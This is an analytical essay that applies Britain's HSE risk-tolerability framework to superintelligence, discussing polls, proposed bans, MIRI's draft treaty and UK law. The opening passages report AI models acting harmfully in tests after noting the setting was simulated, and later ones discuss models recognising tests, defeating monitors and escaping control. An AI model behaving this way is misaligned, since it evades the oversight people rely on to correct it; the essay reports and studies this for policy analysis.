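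The percentages probably exaggerate how often the models would do these things in ordinary use, because an automated tester was trying to provoke them. In these tests, the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. But the table also shows that progress was uneven. Mythos 5 came after Opus 4.6 and was nearly four times as likely to do something severely harmful, which a regulator extrapolating from earlier models would not have expected.

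Anthropic has a partial explanation. It made two versions of Mythos 5 and trained only one of them on tasks that reward a model for accepting failure when it can't finish legitimately. It released the version without this training, because employees found it much more usable and tests showed only a small difference in alignment. Anthropic now considers leaving out the training a mistake, and says it will not accept such a compromise for more powerful models. The episode gives reason for optimism, because the training reduces the problem, but also for pessimism, because a company with an unusually strong interest in safety had the training available and chose the more convenient product.

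Anthropic was assessing its own models, and it has already revised its account once. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment, relying on what the models had written about being in a simulation. It changed that view after further analysis. Its first search had also missed the fourth incident. It has since searched about 481 million transcripts without finding another incident as serious, and has agreed to let METR investigate independently.

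### Confidence in controls for a system nobody has built

None of this would put the extinction risk from today's models in the intolerable region. The incidents harmed organisations' security, and better isolation would have prevented them. HSE would normally respond to such failures by demanding stricter controls. Anthropic also thinks current training methods can probably correct the faults it found.

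Anthropic is much less confident about superintelligence. It calls robustly aligning the extremely powerful models of the future "an unsolved technical challenge" and expects testing to become harder. A more capable model may recognise a test and behave better during it. It may also defeat the monitors, or act in ways too sophisticated for anyone to simulate in advance.

HSE asks for controls that people can feel confident will work in practice, and that confidence usually comes from experience. For example, manufacturers developed safer glazes after lead had poisoned many potters. An AI developer cannot learn from a failure that kills everyone, so it would need good reason to trust its controls before running the system for the first time.

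Optimists expect developers to learn from smaller failures. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, its faults should appear while people can still correct them, and developers can use each model to help check its successor. The summer's incidents partly support this view, since they were serious enough to prompt fixes but did limited damage. But the method works only if every failure before the last fix is survivable. It also depends on companies noticing the early failures, and Anthropic did not find an incident from January until August.

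A developer might also object to HSE's word "inherently". The chemical 2-naphthylamine will always vaporise and cause cancer, because these are properties of the molecule. But developers can change how an AI system behaves by changing its training, so the difficulty of controlling it may be temporary. HSE says that advances in technology have made most risks controllable, which is one reason it rarely considers a ban.

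The case of lead glazes suggests that a risk can be ruled out as uncontrollable even if the difficulty of controlling it is temporary. Britain banned the glazes that nobody had made safe but let potters keep using lead in the forms that manufacturers had made safe. A regulator has to judge the controls that exist. If it had to wait for proof that no control could ever work, it could never ban anything on this ground. Superintelligence would therefore fail the test now but could pass later if somebody found a reliable way to control it.

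HSE also requires the risk to be high, and someone can deny this if they agree with LeCun that the chance of catastrophe is below 0.01%. It is harder for others to deny, because HSE called the risk from 2-naphthylamine high on the grounds that the illness was severe and exposure was difficult to prevent, without estimating how many workers would die. Extinction is far more severe, and the company that published the most detailed study of these failures says that nobody yet knows how to align the systems that might cause it. On the evidence of 2026, this is a stronger argument for putting superintelligence in the intolerable region than any numerical estimate, because it doesn't depend on forecasting the exact risk.

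### What Americans and Britons say about AI

Whether the public refuses AI is less clear, because people who are afraid of something may still want it to continue. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll, found that 38% of US adults were very concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, 35% were somewhat concerned, and 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reported a similar level of fear two weeks earlier.

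When Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of AI development, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until somebody could evaluate its safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, also from September 2026, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported an October AP-NORC poll of US adults in which 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the speed was about right and 8% thought it was too slow.

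Opposition is stronger when pollsters ask about superintelligence. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that more than half of US voters oppose companies building it. In a 2025 poll by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe and controllable. These figures can be consistent with Quinnipiac's 30%, because someone can oppose superintelligence and still want better chatbots. The wording probably matters too. The Future of Life Institute's question made scientific agreement the condition for going ahead, which is easy to support, while Quinnipiac let people choose a slowdown instead of a stop.

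Campaigners sometimes claim more than their polls show. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes the institute's president, Max Tegmark, as saying that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". This figure apparently counts everyone except the 5% who supported the current unregulated development of AI. That would include people who wanted superintelligence quickly but with some rules, and people who had no opinion.

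Many people also worry about the misuse of AI and about jobs. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents. Ortutay and Sanders report that roughly 8 in 10 Americans wanted the government to protect workers, and about as many wanted it to keep AI under human control. A legislature might ban superintelligence to protect jobs, but this would not show that society found the extinction risk intolerable.

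HSE answers to the British public, but nearly all of these polls are American. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reports growing concern in Britain too, though worry about AI's impact is much weaker than a demand for a ban.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only once there is "strong public buy-in" and scientists broadly agree that developers will proceed safely and keep the technology under control. The signatories include the scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Republican strategist Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. Frank Wilczek, who in 1999 helped to reassure people that the Brookhaven collider would not destroy the world, also signed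 it.

The signatories require both safety and public support before anyone may proceed. Although they don't mention HSE, these conditions closely match its two grounds for exclusion, which rule out an activity unless it has trustworthy controls and the public does not refuse it.

HSE's conditions and the Statement's differ when people are undecided. If most people had no opinion about superintelligence, HSE would have no societal concerns to allay, but the signatories would keep the prohibition because they require strong public support to lift it. They would also keep it if scientists were divided about safety. HSE leaves that judgement to the regulator, who could in principle be confident in a control that many scientists doubted. The Statement is therefore stricter than HSE's scheme. It also calls for an outright prohibition, while HSE promises only to consider a ban.

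Critics could say that AI researchers disagree so much that requiring consensus amounts to a permanent ban. Hardin reports that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, told the campaign that the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", because it only requires adequate safety measures. Both descriptions could be accurate, because a requirement for adequate safety stops an activity for as long as nobody can meet it. HSE's rule for the intolerable region works the same way.

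Supporters also argue that the world can do without superintelligence. According to Hardin, they want controllable AI tools for particular problems in health, energy and education. If such tools could provide most of the benefits, superintelligence would resemble raw lead glaze, which potters stopped using while continuing to make pottery. The comparison would be much weaker if some diseases would stay incurable without superintelligence.

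### Do polls and petitions count?

HSE wants public refusal to be "established through existing democratic processes and regulatory mechanisms", which do not include polls or petitions. The Statement has 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. The signatories are self-selected and make up about one person in 115,000 worldwide. Polls use more representative samples, but respondents don't have to hear the opposing case or live with the result. The gap between 30% and 64% also shows how much the answer can depend on the question.

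In HSE's own cases, the authorities did more than count opinions. For young people's work with lead, they published draft regulations and consulted the public. For Canvey Island, Parliament debated the reports and ministers decided. A poll can show politicians that they ought to begin such a process, and it would be odd to ignore a consistent majority just because nobody had yet held a formal consultation. But a regulator who banned an industry because of a poll would be making a decision that belongs to elected politicians.

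This decision does not belong in HSE's ordinary safety assessments either. In guidance on ALARP, HSE (2025) cites the rail crash at Ladbroke Grove, which killed about 30 people, led to a public inquiry and raised doubts about both the rail industry and its regulator. HSE says an operator comparing costs and risks for a particular site should include the risk of multiple deaths but leave out these wider concerns, which the authorities consider when they write the rules. An inspector therefore could not pass or fail a developer on this part of the framework because of an opinion poll.

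In the United States, elected leaders have so far acted against public opinion as measured in polls. Ortutay and Sanders report that President Trump has resisted slowing AI down because he fears that China would gain an advantage, and that 67% of adults disapprove of how he is handling AI. His election does not show that Americans accept the risk, because they did not elect him mainly on this issue, but they also have not refused it through a democratic process.

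HSE also requires that the public's concerns be impossible to allay. It says it can often reassure people by tightening regulation step by step, from guidance to detailed legal requirements to licensing. Quinnipiac found that 86% of Americans would make AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Some of those people might also want a ban, but many would probably be satisfied if the standards were strict and companies obeyed them. Until a government has tried this, nobody can say that the concerns are impossible to allay, so public refusal does not yet put AI in the intolerable region.

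### If experts think the risk is small

HSE's wording allows the public to overrule experts who consider controls adequate. HSE says a majority may believe that companies will not always apply the controls, or may doubt that anyone should run the risk at all.

AI experts have no special authority over either question. Whether a company will keep a safety measure that makes its product less popular depends on incentives and character, which outsiders can also judge. A Quinnipiac poll found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and Anthropic's choice between two versions of Mythos 5 gives them some grounds for doubt. Whether anyone should run the risk at all is a question about values. A person can accept that the chance of extinction is 1 in 100,000 and still deny that a company has the right to impose that risk on them.

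The case for overruling experts is much weaker if the public simply thinks the probability is higher than experts do. If newspapers had frightened most Americans about strangelets in 1999, banning the collider would have been democratic but would have stopped useful research for no benefit. HSE would first respond to a mistaken fear by explaining the evidence, and would consider a ban only if both explanation and stricter regulation had failed.

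Many Americans seem willing to listen to experts about AI. When the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked who should decide how advanced AI develops, people ranked international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations above the companies building it. If those bodies agreed that superintelligence was safe, much of the opposition would probably disappear. They could not offer that reassurance now, because some of the best-known AI researchers are asking for the prohibition.

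## What exactly would be prohibited, and do exceptional reasons allow it?

HSE's framework rules out activities, so anyone who applies it to AI has to name the activity they want stopped. That could be training one model, everything one company does to build more capable models, all frontier training by any developer, or only building superintelligence. The same danger can exceed the upper boundary under one of these descriptions and fall below it under another.

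### Naming the activity

HSE's limit for accidents that kill many people applies to a "single major industrial activity", meaning one whose risk a regulator assesses as a whole. HSE's examples are all the chemical units one company controls on one site, a cross-country pipeline, and a railway line that carries dangerous goods. The closest match in AI is one company's training programme. A single model is too small a unit, just as a single storage tank would be at a chemical works. If a company trained ten models a year and each carried an extinction risk of 1 in 50,000, each model would be well within the public limit of 1 in 10,000 a year, but the programme's risk would be twice the limit.

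HSE also has to decide how far back to trace a danger. When a company stores a flammable liquid, HSE treats the storage as the hazard rather than the liquid's chemistry, because people can store less of the liquid or store it better. The AI system most likely to kill everyone is a superintelligence, but nobody can tell beforehand which training run would produce one. If a law banned only the finished system, a regulator couldn't stop anything until it was too late. People who want to prohibit superintelligence therefore also try to prohibit the steps that lead to it, but it is hard to say which steps those are.

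Two bills from September 2026 show the difficulty. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced one of them, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, in the US Congress. It defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It also covers any system with a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence, such as the capacity to automate AI research. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), the bill would outlaw AI that people already use, because its sponsors say that today's models can automate research.

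HSE's framework would not support such a wide ban if the extinction risk from existing models is low, as Hubinger believes. The sponsors could reply that automated research is the dangerous step, because AI that improves AI might reach superintelligence before anyone noticed. That is a good reason to stop companies from using such models for research, but a weaker reason to stop anyone from possessing them.

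The campaign group ControlAI drafted the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in Britain. The bill defines superintelligence as any AI that could seriously damage national security because it can neutralise or get round the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. It would make it a crime for developers to deliberately improve an AI's ability to do certain things on its own, such as break into computers or acquire money. Automating AI research would also be a crime, but only if the AI influences the aims or methods and no person has approved them before each main stage, so a scientist could still use an AI assistant. Intending to produce benefits would not be a defence, and HSE likewise does not accept benefits as a justification for risks in the intolerable region.

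### Ten developers, each within the limit

Suppose ten companies each train five models a year, and each company adds a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 20,000.

| Activity named | Yearly risk | Share of the public limit |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 1 in 100,000 | A tenth |
| One company's training programme | 1 in 20,000 | Half |
| All frontier training | 1 in 2,000 | Five times |
| Building superintelligence | 1 in 2,000, if nothing else the companies do could cause extinction | Five times |

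Everyone faces the same danger however the regulator defines the activity. If it assesses each company's programme separately, all ten may carry on, but if it assesses frontier training as a whole, all ten must stop until they have cut the total risk by four fifths.

HSE had this problem with nuclear reactors. Its 1988 limit of one considerable accident every 10,000 years covered a whole programme of them. If that limit were divided equally among 20 reactors, each would be allowed one such accident every 200,000 years. In 1992 HSE still thought there was clearly some maximum number of reactors that people could tolerate, but found it "difficult or impossible" to say what it was, because nobody knew how risky future designs would be and competing utilities would probably propose new stations one at a time. HSE therefore used a limit for each plant instead. Whoever decided on a new station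 would have to judge the combined risk from a very broad estimate, taking account of whatever benefit society saw in nuclear power.

AI developers could cite this as a precedent for judging each company separately, and HSE's practical reasons apply to them too, because nobody knows the risk of future AI designs either and the companies compete. But a limit for each plant protects people near a reactor fairly well because few of them live near a second one, whereas everyone alive is exposed to all ten AI companies. If the limit is meant to guarantee each person a minimum of safety, a total risk five times the limit breaks that guarantee whether it comes from one company or ten.

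A regulator could instead divide the limit and allow each of the ten companies 1 in 100,000. An eleventh company could then start only if the others gave up part of their shares. A British regulator would also face the problem that most frontier developers are in the United States and China. HSE had a smaller version of this problem in 1992, when it said it could not include France's reactors in its calculations, although an accident at some of them could affect southern Britain.

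Adding the risks together also assumes that each company contributes a separate danger. Suppose all ten use the same training method, and the only danger is a 1 in 20,000 chance each year that the method proves fatal. The total is then 1 in 20,000 however many companies use it. The real overlap is probably partial, since the companies train their models in similar ways but take different precautions. HSE noticed a similar overlap in safety software, where designers who work independently on the same problem sometimes make the same mistakes. The combined risk from ten companies at 1 in 20,000 each could therefore be anywhere from half the limit to five times the limit.

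### When a ban would end

Under HSE's rule, a ban on AI would last only until developers had shown that the combined risk was below the boundary and that their controls were trustworthy.

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers expect superintelligence built with current methods to end in catastrophe, published a draft treaty that works roughly this way. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* suggests ending the halt once alignment research has succeeded for years, researchers agree that its methods would work on superintelligence, and governments have strong controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored project. MIRI thinks this could take decades. World leaders might also want to solve unemployment and the concentration of power first. Those may be good reasons to wait,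 but under HSE's framework the extinction risk could not justify a halt once developers had brought it below the boundary.

The American bill differs more from HSE's rule. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that the bill would pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules, but would prohibit superintelligence permanently. Because the bill defines superintelligence by what it can do, the prohibition would still apply to a particular system even if someone proved it was safe. HSE's rule would allow such a system, as it allows well-controlled nuclear reactors.

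A halt would still allow most present uses of AI. Under MIRI's draft, people could keep using existing models, and companies could keep developing AI for narrow purposes such as medical diagnosis, self-driving cars and industrial automation, but they would have to stop building more capable general-purpose models. Society would therefore lose mostly future benefits, and would lose the most if some of those benefits could only come from general systems.

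### HSE's exceptions

HSE would allow an activity in the intolerable region to continue if there were "exceptional reasons for the activity or practice to be retained", but it does not define them. The word "retained" suggests something that people already do. On that reading, a developer could more easily claim an exception for today's AI, which hospitals and businesses depend on, than for a superintelligence that nobody has built.

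HSE's clearest example of an exceptional reason is emergency work, such as saving lives, where someone may have to face an intolerable risk for a short time to deal with an existing hazard. Firefighters know the danger and have trained for it. The divers and helicopter pilots whose risks exceeded HSE's limit for workers had at least chosen their jobs. The people exposed to AI extinction risk include billions who have not chosen to face it.

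HSE expects remedial work on hazards that are already widespread, but doing this work does not exempt anyone from a ban. Existing chips and published models are AI's equivalent of asbestos in old buildings. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more computation than MIRI's draft would allow, and had released many of them for anyone to download. MIRI accepts that governments can't stop people from using these models, but it would ban large-scale retraining and have governments find the chips capable of it.

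In the nuclear document, HSE said that if the consequences of a major nuclear accident were certain, people would not willingly accept them for any benefit except "avoiding some even greater misfortune". HSE was explaining why a decision about nuclear power has to take account of how likely an accident is, and did not present this as a test for the intolerable region. Still, avoiding a greater misfortune might be an exceptional enough reason, and AI's defenders offer two reasons of this kind.

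### Could AI prevent something worse?

One exceptional reason might be that AI could protect humanity from other catastrophes, such as engineered pandemics or nuclear war. Suppose building superintelligence carries a one-time 5% chance of extinction but, if it goes well, removes other extinction risks of 1 in 1,000 a year. Without superintelligence, those other risks would add up to 5% in about 51 years. Someone who cares about the next century could reasonably conclude that building it would make humanity safer overall.

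But developers could build superintelligence later. Waiting ten years would expose humanity to about a 1% chance of extinction from the other dangers. If safety research in those ten years reduced the risk from AI from 5% to below about 4%, waiting would be safer. The argument therefore supports building superintelligence eventually much more strongly than it supports building it now.

An urgent enough danger would change this. If ten years of research could make AI perfectly safe, building it immediately would be safer only if other dangers had more than about a 1 in 200 chance of causing human extinction each year. At that rate, humanity would have about a 40% chance of dying out within a century even without AI, which hardly anyone believes. The risk from natural disasters is far lower, since a typical mammal species lasts about a million years. If research were likely to achieve little,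 a smaller danger would be enough to justify building AI immediately, but a developer who made this argument would be admitting that it did not expect to make AI safe.

The comparison with emergency work also fails if a less dangerous tool would work. A fire crew could not justify using explosives if water could put out the fire. Narrow AI systems might detect new viruses or help design vaccines, and MIRI's draft would allow them. A developer who wanted an exception would have to name a catastrophe that a superintelligence could prevent and these systems could not.

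If every medical benefit counted as an exceptional reason, the exception would bring back the weighing of benefits that the intolerable region is supposed to exclude. Those benefits could be large. HSE puts the background risk of dying at about 1 in 100 a year, averaged over a lifetime, so AI that prevented a tenth of all deaths would lower a typical person's risk by 1 in 1,000 a year. HSE makes a similar argument about electricity, which kills a few people each year and saves many more, but it is discussing risks that are already very low.

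### If rivals will build it anyway

The other argument is that one country's ban would achieve almost nothing, because its rivals would carry on. MIRI partly agrees. In late 2025 it estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. It also estimated that if both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably take a couple of years to catch up.

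Suppose two countries are racing to build superintelligence, and everyone faces a yearly extinction risk of 10 in 10,000. Each country's programme is equally likely to be the cause, so each imposes 5 in 10,000. If one country stops, the other builds what its rival would have built a little later, and the total risk falls to 9.5 in 10,000.

| Who continues | Yearly extinction risk |
|---|---|
| Both countries | 10 in 10,000 |
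| Either country alone | 9.5 in 10,000 |
| Neither | 0 |

Each of the two countries imposes a risk of five times the public limit, but if either stopped alone, the total would fall by only half the limit. A regulator that judged each country only by that reduction would pass both, and everyone would still face ten times the limit. The two reductions add up to 1 in 10,000, so this method would hold nobody responsible for the other 9 in 10,000.

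The same reasoning would excuse two factories that each put enough poison into a river to kill everyone who drinks from it. Either owner could truthfully say that closing one factory would save nobody. HSE's limits apply to the risk from a plant, and its operator does not subtract the risk a competitor might create if the plant closed. Both countries would therefore be over the limit. MIRI notes in *An International Agreement* that Elon Musk has said he is taking part because he believes others would build superintelligence anyway. If each developer relies on this belief, each one's decision to continue helps make it true for the others.

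The argument is much stronger if stopping would increase the risk. Suppose the second country is more reckless, and the total risk would rise to 12 in 10,000 if it raced alone. The first country would then make everyone less safe by obeying the limit. This resembles an emergency, in which someone takes a risk to reduce a hazard that already exists, and it is probably the strongest case for an exception for AI.

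A country making the claim would have to show that it is more careful than its rival. Both countries may sincerely believe this of themselves, but at most one can be right. Hurrying to stay ahead also weakens the claim, because it leaves less time for the precautions that are supposed to make the country safer. And HSE allows emergency work only for a short period, so the country would need to be seeking an agreement that made the exception unnecessary. If it refused to negotiate and then cited its rival's progress, it would be relying on a danger it had helped to prolong.

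HSE also says that what people will tolerate may differ "in peace or war", and some governments see AI as a contest for military power. Sobel argues in PoliticsHome that nobody would control a superintelligence built with present methods, so it would endanger the country that made it as much as any other. If he is right, being first would not protect a country from its rival. The rival could still build one, but both countries would be better off if neither did, and each could accept stopping if it could be sure that the other had stopped too. The difficulty would then be verification, which governments have dealt with before in nuclear arms control. A government that thinks it could control the system and use it to dominate others has much less reason to agree to stop.

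The rivalry argument is correct that a national ban would do little by itself. The ban should therefore cover every country that could build superintelligence, because the risk each person faces does not depend on where the developer is.

### Proposals for an international ban

No government has agreed to such a ban. In a House of Lords debate in January 2026, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asked ministers whether they planned to propose an international moratorium on superintelligent AI (Hansard, 2026). In September, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support Sobel's bill and to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek an international agreement. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government replied that the bill was not the right approach. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’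 AI* adds that private members' bills like this one very rarely become law. Sanders and Casar's bill, which would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements, is unlikely to pass Congress. World leaders at the United Nations have called for countries to pace and coordinate AI development. Aguirre's *Statement* (2026) for the Future of Life Institute welcomed the call but said that the situation required practical solutions.

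Countries that joined MIRI's draft treaty would promise not to build superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI able to plan and successfully carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely test a system for that ability or reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. The draft therefore limits the number of arithmetic operations that developers may use in training.

| Operations used in training | Rule |
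|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | No approval needed |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | Inspectors must approve and may monitor the training, and developers may use only listed methods |
| Above 10^24 | Prohibited, unless the treaty's technical body grants an exemption |
| Above 10^23, when retraining a model that existed before the treaty | Prohibited |

Exemptions could cover safety tests, medical technology and self-driving vehicles. The upper limit on training is low, at about a third of the operations that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train V3, a model near the frontier in August 2025. MIRI chose a cautious figure because nobody knows how much training would be dangerous.

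This is a crude measure of risk, but HSE also uses substitutes for direct measures of risk. In the nuclear document, it accepts that a fixed standard may have to reflect what inspectors can accurately measure and therefore enforce. It limits workers' exposure to many toxic substances without knowing how many deaths a given exposure would cause.

The treaty would rely mainly on controlling chips, because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips that only a few companies can make. Within 120 days, each country would have to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s into facilities that inspectors could visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and about two years to reach the 10^24 limit, so cheating with a small hidden group would be slow.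 American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve any training in the monitored band. Countries could also demand inspections at short notice and use their own intelligence services to look for secret projects.

Limiting computation would not be enough. Each year, better methods have cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to about a third of what it was the year before. If this continued for three years, developers could achieve with 10^24 operations what used to take about 27 times as many. MIRI would therefore prohibit research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It admits that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and compliance with this ban would be harder to verify than the location of chips. Inspectors would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. MIRI thinks only thousands or tens of thousands of people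 have the necessary skills, so this may be feasible.

Under the treaty described in MIRI's *Summary* (2026), countries could respond to a violation with sanctions and, as a last resort, targeted cyber or military attacks on the facilities involved. An attack on a nuclear-armed country's data centres could start a war, so the treaty also carries a danger of catastrophe. A country could withdraw after giving 12 months' notice, during which the others could act to ensure it did not keep the means to build superintelligence.

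MIRI does not expect governments to adopt all this at once. It suggests that the United States and China start by tracking their own chips and telling each other about major training runs, then test ways to verify limits before negotiating binding ones. Delay could make the plan less effective. MIRI designed it to control training, and warned that if AI became able to automate much of AI research, governments would also have to control how people use existing models. That automation may be starting. Reason reports that in November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research.

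## Who is bound by the upper boundary, in British law and in AI safety policies?

HSE's upper boundary is a policy that guides regulators in applying the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, which requires employers to reduce risks so far as is reasonably practicable. Imposing a risk above the boundary is not in itself illegal in Britain, though a few limits, such as those on radiation doses, are law. Many AI companies have set themselves a similar boundary by promising not to build a model if they can't keep its risk tolerable, but most have not said how much risk they consider tolerable.

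### A policy for regulators

HSE wrote its 2001 document to explain its own decisions, and says the document is not guidance for employers. Many employers who commented on the draft wanted to copy the method. HSE welcomed this, provided they remembered that a regulator works in a different context and usually considers a wider range of issues than an employer must. HSE also says its numerical limits may need adapting to societal concerns, so a regulator could apply a stricter limit than 1 in 10,000 a year to a danger that threatens everyone.

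The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) says in *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024) that no legal duty requires a risk to be tolerable. Inspectors use tolerability to help decide where to concentrate and how to respond when a site falls short. The duty to take reasonably practicable precautions applies at every level of risk, including the intolerable region.

That duty alone can leave a very dangerous activity legal. *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, HSE's instructions to inspectors of hazardous installations, says that a risk is as low as reasonably practicable if neither the inspectors nor the operator can identify any further measure that looks reasonable. Suppose a developer creates a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of extinction, and nobody knows how to reduce it except by stopping. The developer might then be complying with the Act, unless a court decided that stopping was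 itself a reasonably practicable precaution. The upper boundary is meant to rule out risks this high, but an inspector who relied on it would be applying policy rather than the Act.

### What happens to a nuclear plant above the line

ONR has translated the framework into nine numerical targets for nuclear sites. Each target's upper boundary, called a Basic Safety Level, is guidance for inspectors unless it comes from radiation law. If a plant exceeds one, ONR makes it a priority, expects the operator to reduce the risk as quickly as possible, and considers shutting the plant down or restricting its work.

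ONR allows the plant to keep operating only if the operator shows that no reasonably practicable option would reduce the risk further in the short term. The operator also needs a plan to reduce the risk as soon as it reasonably can. Closing some sites, such as stores of large amounts of hazardous material, would not remove the danger.

The operator's costs therefore still matter above the line. ONR says the level of disproportion there should be "very high", whereas the 2001 framework excludes costs from decisions in that region. In practice, the nuclear boundary is more like a steep increase in what the operator must spend, backed by the threat of closure. An AI developer could cite this as evidence that even the framework's strictest users don't treat its top region as an automatic ban. But the precedent would not help much with a superintelligence that nobody has built, because the developer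 could choose not to build it.

ONR does not mention the electricity a plant generates in its test for whether the plant can stay open. It considers wider factors separately, when it decides what action to take. These include government policy and the possibility that delaying work on one site would increase the risk at another. The claim that a rival would build more dangerous AI is a factor of this kind. A regulator could take it into account, but a developer could not use it to show that it had met its legal duty, because ONR judges whether an operator has met its duty only by what the operator controls. Very occasionally, a decision also depends on something like national security, which ONR says it has neither the knowledge nor the authority to judge.

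ONR will also accept a higher risk for a short time if this leads to a much lower one later, as might happen when workers disturb old waste to make it safe. It expects the operator to show that it controls the hazard throughout. Someone could defend building superintelligence in the same way, as a brief danger that would protect humanity from other dangers, but AI developers cannot yet show that they would control it throughout.

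ONR does not apply the framework to security threats, because they come from an "intelligent adversary" who plans, and whose behaviour does not lend itself to numerical estimates. It instead makes a qualitative assessment of the threat, the vulnerability of the target and the possible consequences. An AI that was trying to escape human control would be such an adversary. Unlike a pipe, a capable AI might look for the weakest part of the safety system, so past failure rates would be little help in predicting what it would do next. This counts against using numerical limits for AI takeover, though it hardly makes the danger more tolerable.

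### When companies set their own targets

Engineers in the chemical industry have complained about how companies use HSE's limits. In *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* (Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, 2018), four safety consultants describe errors they find in layer of protection analysis, a method for deciding whether a hazardous process needs another automatic safety system and how reliable it must be. A risk target that is too lenient leaves the process underprotected, while one that is too strict leads the company to buy an expensive system it does not need. Companies set these targets themselves, and the consultants report that similar sites with similar hazards sometimes use targets that differ by orders of magnitude.

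If the limit on one person's risk is 1 in 100,000, it is still 1 in 100,000 when ten people are exposed, because a person's own risk does not change when others share it. A common mistake is to tighten the limit to 1 in a million. The number of people matters for the separate limit on accidents that kill many. Errors also arise because the limits apply to the total risk, while each analysis covers only one accident scenario. Companies usually allow for this by making the target for each scenario ten times stricter, assuming that a site has about ten scenarios of similar size. An AI company that assessed biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control separately would need a similar adjustment, or it could allow itself the full limit for each.

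Stanley and colleagues also noticed that HSE's 2012 guidance described risks above the line for multiple deaths as "uncomfortably high" instead of "intolerable". They think this is probably because HSE does not force companies to reduce such risks merely because they are above the line. If so, the strictest limit on extinction risk is also one of the weakest in practice.

They accept the limits themselves and object only to misuse. They acknowledge that the limits are "not laid down in law" but say that industry has accepted them for many years. Companies that use their own criteria for a major chemical site usually have to show that these are at least as strict as HSE's. The boundary therefore has some authority over companies even though it is not a legal duty.

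Stanley and his colleagues suggest that new chemical sites aim for a risk ten times lower than existing ones, where adding safety systems to old equipment may be hard. HSE is similarly strict about new houses near chemical plants. It advises planning authorities, which make the final decision, against most housing developments where a resident's risk of death would exceed 10 in a million a year, a tenth of its limit for the public. One reason is that refusing permission for houses costs little compared with making an existing plant safer. A regulator could likewise be stricter about superintelligence than about AI that people already use. The comparison is weaker if superintelligence would bring enormous benefits, because refusing it would mean losing them.

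### Limits that are law

The upper boundary is sometimes more than advice, because some limits bind employers. Regulations limit the radiation dose a worker may receive, and ONR says that an operator who exceeds a legal dose limit must restore compliance and may face enforcement. In 2001 HSE described similar limits for dangerous substances in the air and placed them at the boundary between the intolerable and tolerable regions.

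These legal limits apply to quantities inspectors can measure, such as a dose or a concentration. HSE set the limits for substances in the air at the level that was reasonably practicable in the kind of work where exposure was hardest to control. If a government set a limit for AI this way, the limit would depend on what developers could achieve where risk was hardest to control, and might be far too lenient. A limit designed to prevent extinction would have to start from how much risk people should face, even if no developer could yet meet it.

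Licensing gives regulators another way to enforce a policy. Nobody may operate a nuclear reactor in Britain without a site licence, which carries 36 conditions. Breaking a condition is an offence that can lead to an unlimited fine or prison. The regulator can refuse permission to a plant whose risk is too high, even if the risk limit it applies is not in any statute. Developers do not need an equivalent licence to train an AI model.

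### Could British law already stop an AI developer?

Section 3 of the 1974 Act requires employers to ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that their business does not expose people who don't work for them to health or safety risks. The duty is not limited to particular technologies, so it applies to companies that employ people in Britain to train AI. Because the courts have interpreted "risk" as the possibility of danger, a prosecutor would not have to wait until an AI had harmed someone. Section 3 could therefore cover extinction risk, but this is untested.

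A developer would have several defences. HSE expects employers to deal only with reasonably foreseeable causes of harm, and a developer could argue that human extinction is not reasonably foreseeable. That would be difficult if its own senior researchers had publicly warned of it. A better defence might be that other people's decisions come between training a model and any catastrophe. British law would also be harder to apply to most of the companies building the most capable models, because they are in the United States and China, although Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

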